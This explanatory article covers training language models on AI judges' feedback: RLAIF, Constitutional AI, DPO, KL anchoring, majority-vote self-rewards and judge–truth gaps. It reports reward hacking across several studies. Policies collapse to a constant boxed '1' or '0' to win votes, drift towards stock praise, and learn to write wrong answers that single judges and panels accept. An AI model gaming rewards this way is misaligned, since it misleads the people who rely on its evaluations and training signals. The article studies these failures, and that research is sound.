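# When AI models judge each other in repeated training rounds: drift from human judgement and anchoring to the original model

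## How a model is trained on the judgements of another model

In training on AI feedback, the language model being trained writes outputs and a second model scores, compares or criticises them. A training step then makes the better-rated outputs more likely. The second model is often the first one with a different prompt. The method descends from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid annotators pick the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the annotators with a model.

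In *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course on post-training (the stage after a model's first pass over a huge body of text), Lambert recounts that people first argued over whether AI feedback worked, and that it then became the default. Problems start when developers run it for many rounds without outside input. Two models, or one model in two roles, can settle on outputs that score highly with both but that people find wrong, odd or empty. The main safeguard is an anchor, a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its original version.

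### One round of the loop

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs and answers by drawing from that distribution. Training changes the probabilities. The *judge* is the model that scores, compares or critiques the policy's outputs.

Each round begins with the policy answering a batch of prompts, usually several times each so that the answers can be compared. The judge takes these answers and a rubric or written principle as input, and returns a score, a choice or a critique. The training method determines how this output is used.

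In reinforcement learning, the verdict becomes a *reward*, a single number for each output. The update makes outputs with rewards above the policy's average more likely and the rest less likely. The method doesn't require anyone to supply a correct answer, so it suits tasks such as giving advice, where many answers are good.

Trainers usually convert comparisons into numerical rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every output has a hidden reward and that the chance of output A beating output B depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning, and if A's reward is one point higher, it has a 73% chance. They fit a separate network, called a reward model, to thousands of comparisons and use its scores from then on.

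Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use that network. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a policy and a frozen copy of its starting point together imply a reward for each output, which is higher the more the policy has raised that output's probability above the copy's. Training can therefore work directly from preference pairs, each made of a preferred and a rejected output for the same prompt. Each step raises the preferred output's probability relative to the rejected one's, with the strongest push on pairs where the rejected output currently has the higher implied reward.

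After the update, the new policy answers a new batch and the judge scores those answers. The loop is closed if no human label or ground truth enters at any point, but many real systems are only partly closed. For example, in *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for training models that reason about sound, the judge is a copy of the policy's weights. It compares lines of reasoning two at a time, and each line's score is its average result against the others in its group. The training multiplies that score by a weight and adds it to a separate reward for the final answer, so the judge's score mostly serves to rank lines of reasoning that receive the same outcome reward.

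### The reference model and KL divergence

The frozen copy in DPO is an example of a *reference model*, or anchor, a model that the policy is penalised for moving away from. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one too, and subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the policy's distance from it (the KL penalty). Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. A reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was trained on, so the policy should stay near that text. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

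This distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. Suppose a user asks why a bank refused a loan, and only three replies are possible.

| Reply | Reference model | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Answer with a caveat | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Answer after a paragraph of sympathy | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each reply contributes the policy's probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The three contributions are −0.183, −0.081 and +0.659. Their sum, the divergence, is about 0.395 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If training had moved the probabilities only to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the divergence would have been 0.008. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

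KL divergence depends on the direction of measurement, so it is not strictly a distance. Swapping the two columns of the same table gives 0.360 instead of 0.395. Trainers normally put the policy first because they can then estimate the divergence from the policy's own outputs. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from the same course, describes how they sample text from the policy, compute how probable each model makes that text, and take the difference of the logarithms. The result measures only how far the policy has moved, so it would still be 0.395 if customers loved the paragraph of sympathy.

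### Constitutional AI

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first large-scale method of this kind. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels on harmful outputs. For harmlessness, the only human guidance was sixteen short principles, called the "constitution", and a few worked examples used in the prompts.

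In the first, supervised stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful receives a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer, and it usually gives one. The researchers then prompt the same model to criticise its answer under a randomly chosen principle and to rewrite the answer in response. They did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, 42,496 of them written by people. They then trained a pretrained model to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewrites were still less harmful than the original answers.

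In the second stage, the model from stage one writes two answers to a harmful prompt, and a feedback model answers a multiple-choice question about which is better under a given principle. Bai and colleagues recorded the probability that the feedback model gave to each option, so the labels kept some of its uncertainty. They mixed 182,831 of these machine comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a preference model (their name for a reward model) on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning against it. Crowdworkers who talked to the resulting models rated them less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm. People therefore no longer supplied the harmlessness labels, but they still supplied the helpfulness labels and compared the final models.

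With too much training, the policy became harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or it added stock comfort, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to them. Bai and colleagues called this Goodharting, after the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is more commonly called *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers and used all sixteen when labelling. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and clamping them to between 40% and 60% made the policy less extreme. The evidence for these fixes comes largely from the researchers' own reading of samples.

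Bai and colleagues also anticipated repeated rounds, in which new AI feedback would keep the preference model up to date as the policy changed and the whole process could run without people. They warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to deploy models that nobody has properly observed. Anthropic has since used the practice more widely. It wrote in January 2026 that Claude uses its present constitution to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses, that can be used to train future versions of Claude.

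### Critiques of critiques

A single judge reading a long argument may miss a mistake. Recursive self-critiquing, proposed in 2025, adds further levels of judges. A critic reads two answers to a question and decides which of them, if either, is right. A second-level critic reads the question, the answers and two such critiques, then reaches its own verdict, and a third level can do the same again. The hypothesis is that checking a critique is easier than writing one, much as checking a solution is easier than finding one, and that this stays true at each level. The method is meant to help people supervise models more capable than they are, with a person reading only the top level. If the final verdict is used as a reward without a person reading it, the critics together act as the judge in a closed loop.

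*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that was trained in almost this way to write mathematical proofs. Experts first graded a sample of proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier learned to predict those grades. But the verifier could still get full reward for giving a bad proof the correct low grade, even if it invented the errors it listed. So experts also graded the verifier's analyses, and a meta-verifier learned from these grades to check whether the listed errors existed and justified the score. The verifier's reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, and the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

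The verifier's grades then served as the reward for the proof writer. As the proofs improved, the verifier needed harder training examples, and humans labelled a smaller share of them. For each new proof, the system ran several independent analyses and had the meta-verifier vote on each analysis that reported a problem. If the vote upheld enough analyses with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof received a score of 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were discarded. In the last two rounds, this pipeline replaced human annotation entirely.

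Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, and human experts graded the final competition results, including five of six problems solved from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a very strong case for a nearly closed loop, in large part because the subject is mathematics. A second reader can check whether a claimed gap in a proof exists, but there is no comparable way to check whether a reply to a distressed stranger is kind or only superficially nice.

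### Why developers want less human labour

The most obvious reason to train on AI labels instead of human ones is that they cost less. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated 6 cents for an AI label and 67 cents for a human one. Lambert's more recent figures are under a cent for an AI label and from one dollar to more than ten for a human one. AI labels also arrive faster, and when developers change the objective, they can edit a few principles and relabel everything.

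Bai and colleagues gave a further reason, which they called scaling supervision. Human annotators can do little to correct models that match or exceed people at a task. Shao and colleagues met a version of this problem when errors in proofs became too subtle to annotate quickly. Bai and colleagues set two conditions, that the supervising model keep pace with the policy in ability and that it stay aligned with what its developers intended.

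Most of the risk comes from the second condition. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers answer A with the probability that a model does. The result then depends on how well the two probabilities match and how the mismatch affects training. Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. Noise tends to average out over many thousands of labels, but bias doesn't, because it shifts every label in the same direction in every round.

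### Agreement without approval

In a hypothetical example, a bank wants a model to answer its customers' letters. In each round, the model writes 1,000 replies, a copy of the model accepts or rejects each one, and the bank uses DPO to train the model on these verdicts. A panel of customers also reads a sample of the replies every round, but the bank doesn't use their opinions in training.

| Round | Judge accepts | Customers approve | Gap (percentage points) |
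|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 51% | 3 |
| 2 | 63% | 53% | 10 |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 25 |
| 4 | 86% | 52% | 34 |
| 5 | 94% | 51% | 43 |

By round five, nearly every reply opens by praising the customer's question and closes with a list of next steps, even when none are needed. The copy accepts almost all of these replies, but customers are no better served than in round one. This is *idiosyncratic agreement*, when the models in a loop approve of outputs that people would not accept. The last column is the *judge–truth gap*, the share of outputs the judge accepts minus the share that is correct. Here, customers' approval stands in for correctness. The panel is a *held-out check*, a test against human labels or ground truth that is never used as a training signal. Without the panel, the bank would see only the second column, which looks like steady progress.

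*Model collapse* is a different failure, in which models degrade as they learn from the text of earlier models with no judge selecting among the outputs. Rare facts and styles tend to vanish first. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought the term to wide attention. In a judged loop, the selection itself causes the damage, and the text can stay fluent throughout.

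An experiment has produced something close to the invented run, although without training any weights. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge gave scores and advice, and the author revised. This cycle started from 23 essays by real applicants and ran five times. Three human annotators graded each draft by the same rubric. The judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed and stayed high, while the human scores lagged well behind and fell at the last revision. Grammar and punctuation scores were the only ones that kept rising from both the judge and the annotators.

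GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and human scores for its essays began to rise in the later drafts, which suggests that the problem is smaller in more capable models. Pan and colleagues suspect that a model that both writes and judges is prone to the same shortcuts in each role, so revision pushes the essay towards text that it misjudges in both. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods in which models learn from written feedback, reports that self-correction also gets worse when the critic misses the same errors as the writer.

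Shared weights cannot fully explain the result of the essay experiment, however. A second copy of the judge, which read each draft without the preceding conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between judge and human scores was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. In most training loops the judge, like that second copy, reads each output without earlier context, so the essay result does not directly apply to them. In those loops, the drift comes from weight updates, each of which makes whatever the judge overrates a little more common in the next batch.

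## Why rewarding agreement leads to identical answers

The simplest closed loop uses a majority-vote reward, the most basic of the self-consistency rewards, which reward a model for agreeing with itself. The trainer samples many outputs for one question, treats the most common final answer as correct, and rewards every output that ends in it, without any model reading or grading them. A model acting as a judge may overrate answers of a certain style or length, but a majority vote counts only final answers, so it goes wrong only where the model often makes the same mistake.

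When a model attempts a maths problem many times, the correct attempts all end at the same number, while the wrong ones tend to give different answers. The most common answer is therefore right more often than a single attempt is, and as long as that holds, a trainer can use it in place of an answer key.

### A reward that leaves out the question

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, define the reward for an output y as follows:

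r(y) = 1 if answer(y) equals the majority answer, and 0 otherwise.

The average reward on a prompt is then the share of outputs that agree with the majority, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when all outputs agree. The formula doesn't include the question or the true answer. A model that answers each problem correctly 80% of the time earns about 0.8, while a model that writes "1" after every question earns 1.0, the same as a model that is always correct.

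Giving the same response to every prompt is therefore an optimal policy under this reward, and Shafayat and colleagues expect training to produce it whenever it is easier to learn than the mathematics. Their algorithm scales each update by the difference between an output's reward and the average reward of the other outputs to the same prompt. If all the outputs agree, every difference is zero, and only the KL penalty still moves the policy away from identical answers.

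### A vote over 32 samples

Suppose that on one problem a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. A typical set of 32 samples has about 13 copies of the wrong answer and 10 of the right one. The 13 copies of the wrong answer each get a reward of 1, and all other samples get 0. Subtracting the average of the other 31 rewards from each sample's own reward gives +0.61 for each of the 13 and −0.42 for every other sample, including the 10 correct ones, so the update makes the right answer rarer.

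The result of the vote depends partly on chance. The wrong answer wins in about 72% of such sets, the right answer wins in about 22%, and the rest are ties. Adding samples makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, which here is wrong, and with around 370 samples the wrong answer would win 99% of the time.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where repeated updates lead. In their calculation the anchor is the policy at the start of each round, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If the round runs until it reaches the best policy for that round's labels, training multiplies the probability of every output with the majority answer by e^(1/β) and rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. A majority answer with share p moves to

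p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, which keeps the steps small enough to see, the example runs like this if the wrong answer wins every vote.

| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Over five rounds the average reward climbs from 0.40 to 0.99 and accuracy drops from 30% to half a percent.

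He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same from round to round and each update raises its share, that share converges to 1. The remaining gap is multiplied by about e^(−1/β) each round. This rate assumes an idealised update. A real round takes one gradient step, which goes only part of the way, so the drift is slower but in the same direction.

The same arithmetic explains why the method can work. If the model gave the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time, the right answer would win the vote more than nine times in ten, and training would raise its share from 30% towards 100%.

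The theorem treats each prompt separately and predicts that the model will settle on one answer to each question, though the answers can differ between questions. Convergence on the same answer to every question goes beyond the theorem and depends on all prompts sharing the same weights.

### Self-Rewarded Training and its collapse

Shafayat and colleagues built the vote into a method called Self-Rewarded Training, which they ran on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters. At each step, they sampled 32 solutions to each of 16 problems and subtracted a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 from the reward. They used three training sets without their answers: 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark, 919 from past papers of the AIME (an American school competition), and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, mostly from a competition-training website. For comparison, they trained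 a second copy of the model on the true answers, and tested both on competition problems outside the training sets.

On MATH and AIME, the model trained on votes did about as well as the model trained on true answers. On MATH, AIME and DAPO, the vote-trained model's peak test accuracy was roughly double that of the original model. On DAPO, it matched the model trained on true answers at first, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then got worse, while the other model kept improving. The MATH run also collapsed when training continued past two full passes through the data.

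When accuracy fell on DAPO, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The KL penalty was on throughout, but its weight of 0.001 was far too small to offset a reward of 1. After 1,200 steps, the model was answering every prompt with a few unrelated tokens and a boxed 1. When asked how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it output only "espionage" followed by a boxed 1, though the correct answer is 8. The reward counts only the boxed answer, so it did not penalize nonsense before the box.

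The same method did not collapse when the researchers trained directly on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The model settled on one answer per problem, the reward levelled off, and accuracy stayed up. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that with so few problems, the model reaches agreement on each one separately and then has no disagreement left to reduce. With a large dataset, they suggest, the model keeps seeing new problems on which its samples disagree, so it gains by learning an answer that wins the vote even on unseen problems. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits both results.

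A model can still reason correctly after its final answers have collapsed to a single value. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, on science questions with a vote over 16 samples and the same KL weight of 0.001. It improved for a while and collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, one prompt asked for a sucrose solution of a given strength in 100 grams of water. The model correctly multiplied 0.2 moles by 342 grams per mole to get 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. Another prompt asked for the top speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against friction proportional to its speed. The model correctly derived τ₀/k and again answered 0. Both outputs earned the full reward because the other samples had also answered 0. Someone checking only the working or only the reward would probably have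 missed the collapse.

A year earlier, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had used almost the same example, a model that answers "0" to every maths problem, to illustrate how a policy could exploit a majority vote.

Careful tuning delays the collapse but does not prevent it. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with five self-consistency rewards, and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL weight and number of samples. Nearly every setting ended in decline, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Rewards based on the model's confidence in its own words, without a vote, also failed. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an output. Each extra token lowers that product, so the model's answers became too short. Two others averaged confidence over the tokens, and the model padded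 its answers with repetition, which is easy to predict.

### Why wrong votes can still give useful updates

The early gains are still hard to explain. If voting only reinforces the model's most common answer to each question, the model should not start solving problems it used to get wrong.

He and colleagues trained the model with a confidence reward on 25 problems, one at a time, and mostly saw entrenchment. Its preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became surer of what it already preferred. But when they trained it on six problems where the best-rewarded output was mostly wrong, it began to get two unseen problems right, so something useful had transferred between problems despite the bad labels.

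Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation for how training on majority votes can improve a model's answers even on prompts where the majority is wrong. Each prompt in a batch contributes a gradient, a direction in which it would push the weights, and the training step applies their sum. At batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. In the first batch for one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts. The researchers estimate that the update still made a correct answer more likely on 82% of them, because the gradients from the other prompts outweighed the one from the wrong label.

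On this account, the number of wrong votes matters less than whether they push in a common direction. Unrelated errors add up like the steps of a random walk, so their total grows with the square root of the number of prompts. The correct gradients share a direction, so beyond a few dozen prompts their total grows almost in proportion to the number of prompts. Quadrupling a large batch therefore roughly halves the size of unrelated errors relative to the correct gradients.

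If the errors share a direction too, both totals grow at the same rate and no batch size helps. In that case, the part of the error that turns the update off course settles at this size relative to the true update:

ε · (s_e / s_g) · √(ρ_e / ρ_g).

Here ε is the share of prompts with a wrong majority, s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the error gradients and the correct gradients, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how well the gradients of each type line up with one another. Suppose 30% of the majorities are wrong and the sizes are equal. If the error gradients line up as well as the correct ones, the update's deviation stays at 0.3. If they line up fifty times less well, it falls to 0.04. For real majority votes, Wilson and colleagues measured error gradients 30 to 60 times less aligned than the correct gradients, which is about the alignment that a random reward produces.

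They also deliberately corrupted the true labels, either by flipping some at random or by flipping the same share according to a rule that marked the longest correct outputs wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. They then compared the direction of each resulting update with that of the update from true labels, after correcting for sampling noise. A value of 1 means the directions match, and a negative value means the update from corrupted labels points away from the update from true labels.

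| Reward | Labels that differ from the truth | Direction compared with true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Flips by the length rule | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Flips by the length rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Flips by the length rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |

(The 1.011 is sampling error, since the true value cannot exceed 1.) So when a fifth of the labels are wrong, the update can be nearly perfect or nearly useless, depending on what the errors have in common. The vote's direction matched that of the true answers on all five models tested, from two model families.

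This is good evidence about single updates but much weaker evidence about long runs, because the training runs lasted 26 steps on one model. Even in these short runs, accuracy on 500 test problems (scored by majority over 64 samples) rose more with true answers than with votes, from 74.7% to 84.5% by step 20, compared with 77.2% for votes. Over the nine steps that the researchers examined, the vote's errors also accumulated slightly faster than they would in a random walk.

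The account also fits the collapse, because a habit of answering "1" is an error shared across prompts, and a bigger batch will not cancel it. Batch size may also have contributed to the trouble in Self-Rewarded Training, which used 16 problems per step. That is fewer than the 37 to 66 prompts at which Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal overtakes the prompt-specific noise, although they measured this on other models.

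### Taking the labels from somewhere else

In a plain vote, the policy being trained also produces the labels it is rewarded for matching. One fix is to take the labels from a model that changes less during training. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem and trained against those fixed labels. Training became much more stable, and the final performance was comparable.

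Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, with 33% of majorities correct against 35%, but delivered only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for fresh votes. The policy learns more slowly from fixed labels, but it cannot shift them towards a constant answer. A run of 20 steps is too short for that protection to matter.

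In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attribute the collapse to a "self-consistent illusion", in which the reward comes from the same model answering the same wording of the question. They tried three ways to avoid this. In the first, they rephrase each question and use the majority answer to one wording to grade the outputs for the other. In the second, they take the votes from a teacher model, which is a running average of past versions of the policy. The teacher follows the current policy quickly at first, then more and more slowly. The third method combines the other two.

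The methods had stable training curves and beat other self-rewarding methods by 3.31% on average. Their accuracy gains over plain voting were modest and uneven. With Qwen3-8B-Base trained on MATH, the three versions scored between 80.8% and 81.4% on the benchmark's 500 test problems, compared with 79.8% for plain voting and 82.6% for training with true answers. On the 2024 AIME, all three did slightly worse than plain voting.

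The constant answer also remains optimal under all three. A model that writes "1" after every question also writes it after the rephrased question, so rephrasing gives no protection once the model always answers this way. The slow teacher gives more protection, because if the policy suddenly switches to "1" while the teacher still answers properly, the new outputs get no reward. But if the policy shifted gradually, the teacher would shift with it.

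Another approach is to reward the working as well as the result. The method in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* collects the different final answers that a model gives to a question. At each intermediate step, it checks which of these answers has the highest probability under the model, and it gives a higher reward to outputs whose steps favour their own final answer from early on. That should penalise a calculation that heads for 68.4 and ends in 0, at least while some samples still answer 68.4. Once every sample answers 0, that is the only candidate, so every step favours it by default. The method includes an exploration bonus to keep the answers varied. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct it reached 68.2% on the MATH test problems, against 67.8% for plain voting, which is too small a difference to be strong evidence that it works better.

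### When agreement tracks the truth

Majority voting improves a model only if, for most prompts, the right answer is already its most common one before training starts. This depends largely on its earlier training. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only the Qwen models with extra maths training improved. Llama-3.2-3B failed at first, but made real gains after further training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked solutions with the reasoning written out. The worked solutions mattered most, since the same text followed by training on final solutions alone was not enough.

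Easy problems help for the same reason. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, the collapse did not appear in three passes through the data. They could identify that third without an answer key by choosing the problems on which the original model's answers agreed most. This limits the method, because developers most want to avoid needing labels for problems too hard for people to mark, where a model's most common answer is least likely to be right.

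For votes to work, the remaining errors must differ from prompt to prompt. Arithmetic slips mostly do, but errors from a widespread misconception do not. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail on such misconceptions, or when a trainer reuses the same prompts until errors on them build up.

Training also needs a check that these conditions still hold, and a small held-out set is enough. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best at that step.

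Rewarding agreement requires a short final result, such as a number or a formula, that the trainer can extract from each answer and compare. Letters, essays and advice, including a bank's replies to its customers, have no such result, so developers need a judge that reads the text.

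## How a judge's errors become the trained model's habits

A majority vote rewards a wrong answer only if the policy already gives it more often than any other, but a judge that reads the text can reward a wrong answer the policy has written only once. Training with such a judge spreads the errors it overlooks, even if the judge never changes.

Suppose a policy always answers a certain question incorrectly. Half of its answers look sound, and the judge accepts 90% of these. The other half contain an obvious mistake, and the judge accepts 20% of them. Each round retrains the policy to reproduce the accepted answers in the same proportions. The sound-looking answers outnumber the others by 4.5 to 1 after one round, 20 to 1 after two and 91 to 1 after three. The judge's acceptance rate rises from 55% to 77%, then 87%, then 89%, even though its standard hasn't changed and every answer is still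 wrong.

On questions that the policy sometimes gets right, training makes the right answers more common too, because a competent judge accepts most of them. But if the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers that look sound, then by the same calculation, one round raises the ratio of right answers to these wrong ones by only about 6%.

### The judge–truth gap and its ceiling

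Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, works out the size of the judge–truth gap from three numbers. They are the policy's accuracy, the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) and its false-negative rate (the share of correct answers it rejects). Together they give the share of all answers that the judge accepts:

pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate.

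Subtracting the accuracy gives

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate.

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, 200 of them correct. The judge rejects 10 of the correct answers (5%) and accepts 480 of the 800 wrong ones (a 60% false-positive rate). It passes 670 answers, or 67%, when only 20% are correct, so it overstates the policy's accuracy by 47 percentage points (0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.47). If training raises the false-positive rate to 95% and changes nothing else, the judge passes 950 answers and the gap grows to 75 points.

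The gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy, which here is 80 points, because no judge can pass more than 100% of the answers. If a policy is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts everything overstates its accuracy by only five points. The room for error is largest on tasks the policy can barely do.

A bad judge can still have a small gap. If it rejected all 200 correct answers and accepted 200 of the wrong ones, it would pass exactly 20%, and the gap would be zero. Zhou therefore also tracks the judge's *discrimination*, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong ones. In the earlier example, training lowers it from 0.35 to zero.

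### A model grading its own arithmetic

Zhou tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In the main runs, one model with 4 billion parameters was both policy and judge. Zhou switched off the policy's step-by-step reasoning and had it return only a final answer and a short trace of its working, so that the judge would have plenty of errors to catch or miss. This kept the policy's accuracy near 20%.

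In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. Zhou prompted the judge to act as a strict grader and solve each problem independently, but gave it no reference answer. The judge scored each answer between 0 and 1, and Zhou counted 0.5 or more as acceptance. DPO then trained the policy on pairs of an accepted and a rejected answer to the same question. At 20% accuracy, all four answers should be wrong on at least 41% of questions, and any preferred answer to those questions is wrong too. Zhou also compared the policy's final answers to 1,319 held-out test questions with the dataset's solutions.

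The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs with different random seeds, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between pass rate and accuracy was 73.5 points, close to its ceiling of 79.1. When Zhou continued the training for five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap (points) | Gap after training (points) | Wrong answers accepted after training |
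|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6% |
| 8B model, reasoning off | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0% |
| 4B model, reasoning on | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0% |
| 4B model, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 | not reported |

With reasoning on, the gap was small because the policy made few errors. The judge still accepted more than half of those it made.

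The same model was both judge and policy, so a change in the judge could have raised the pass rate. Zhou ruled this out by having the untrained judge grade the policy's wrong answers from before and after training. The untrained judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4B model and from 44% to 93% for the 8B model, which had started out as the strictest judge. The newly accepted wrong answers were neatly laid out but had faulty arithmetic. They were shorter on average than the earlier ones, so the judge wasn't simply rewarding length.

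In a control run, Zhou kept the data and algorithm the same but rewarded answers that matched the true solution. The judge–truth gap moved by less than one point, and accuracy rose by about three points. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO.

The result was less regular with other models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was both the judge and the trained model, the gap widened less, probably because this judge accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start. With Google's Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs while accuracy stayed where it was, and the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two runs, neither number rose. The five runs differed only in their random seed, so a developer who had tried only one of those last two seeds could have concluded that the setup was safe.

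Selecting the outputs a judge rates highest can widen the gap between its ratings and the true results, even without training. Zhou had a 1.7B model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then used the same model as judge and kept the program it rated highest. With one candidate per problem, the judge overstated the pass rate by 20 percentage points. With 16 candidates it overstated the rate by 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed their unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap also depended on the judge's prompt. On the same 1,920 programs, a Llama judge understated the chosen programs' pass rate by 11 points under a strict prompt and overstated it by 72 under a lenient one.

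### Why a panel accepts the same errors

One safeguard is to check the judge's grades against those of other models. Zhou had five judges grade the 4B policy's wrong answers from before and after training, and also tried a panel of judges from three model families that accepted an answer only if all three agreed.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
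| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 43.8% | 55.2% |

These figures come from the seed on which the panel did best. Over three seeds, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training. Four of these five judges had no part in the training, so the policy had learned to write errors that language models in general tend to accept, not just errors that one model accepts.

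The panel failed because each judge had become lenient and their errors overlapped. If the errors had been unrelated, the judges would still have unanimously accepted 47% of the wrong answers (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). The overlap added another eight percentage points. Nearly all the protection came from the Llama judge, which accepted 56.8% of the wrong answers on its own, but its strictness also led it to reject about a third of the correct ones.

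Zhou explains the overlap with a simple model in which each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. The panel is then also more likely to accept a more plausible answer, under any voting rule in which an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer. Adding judges or switching from a majority to unanimity lowers the starting rate, but the panel still can't reject an answer that looks right to every judge.

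Training against the panel didn't help either. When Zhou made unanimous approval the reward, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not change. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

The overlap exists before any training. Kohli measured it in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), using nine models from seven families and 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had each labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. A standard formula converts a panel's average error correlation φ (0 if the members err independently, 1 if they always err together) into an equivalent number of independent voters:

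effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ), where k is the number of judges.

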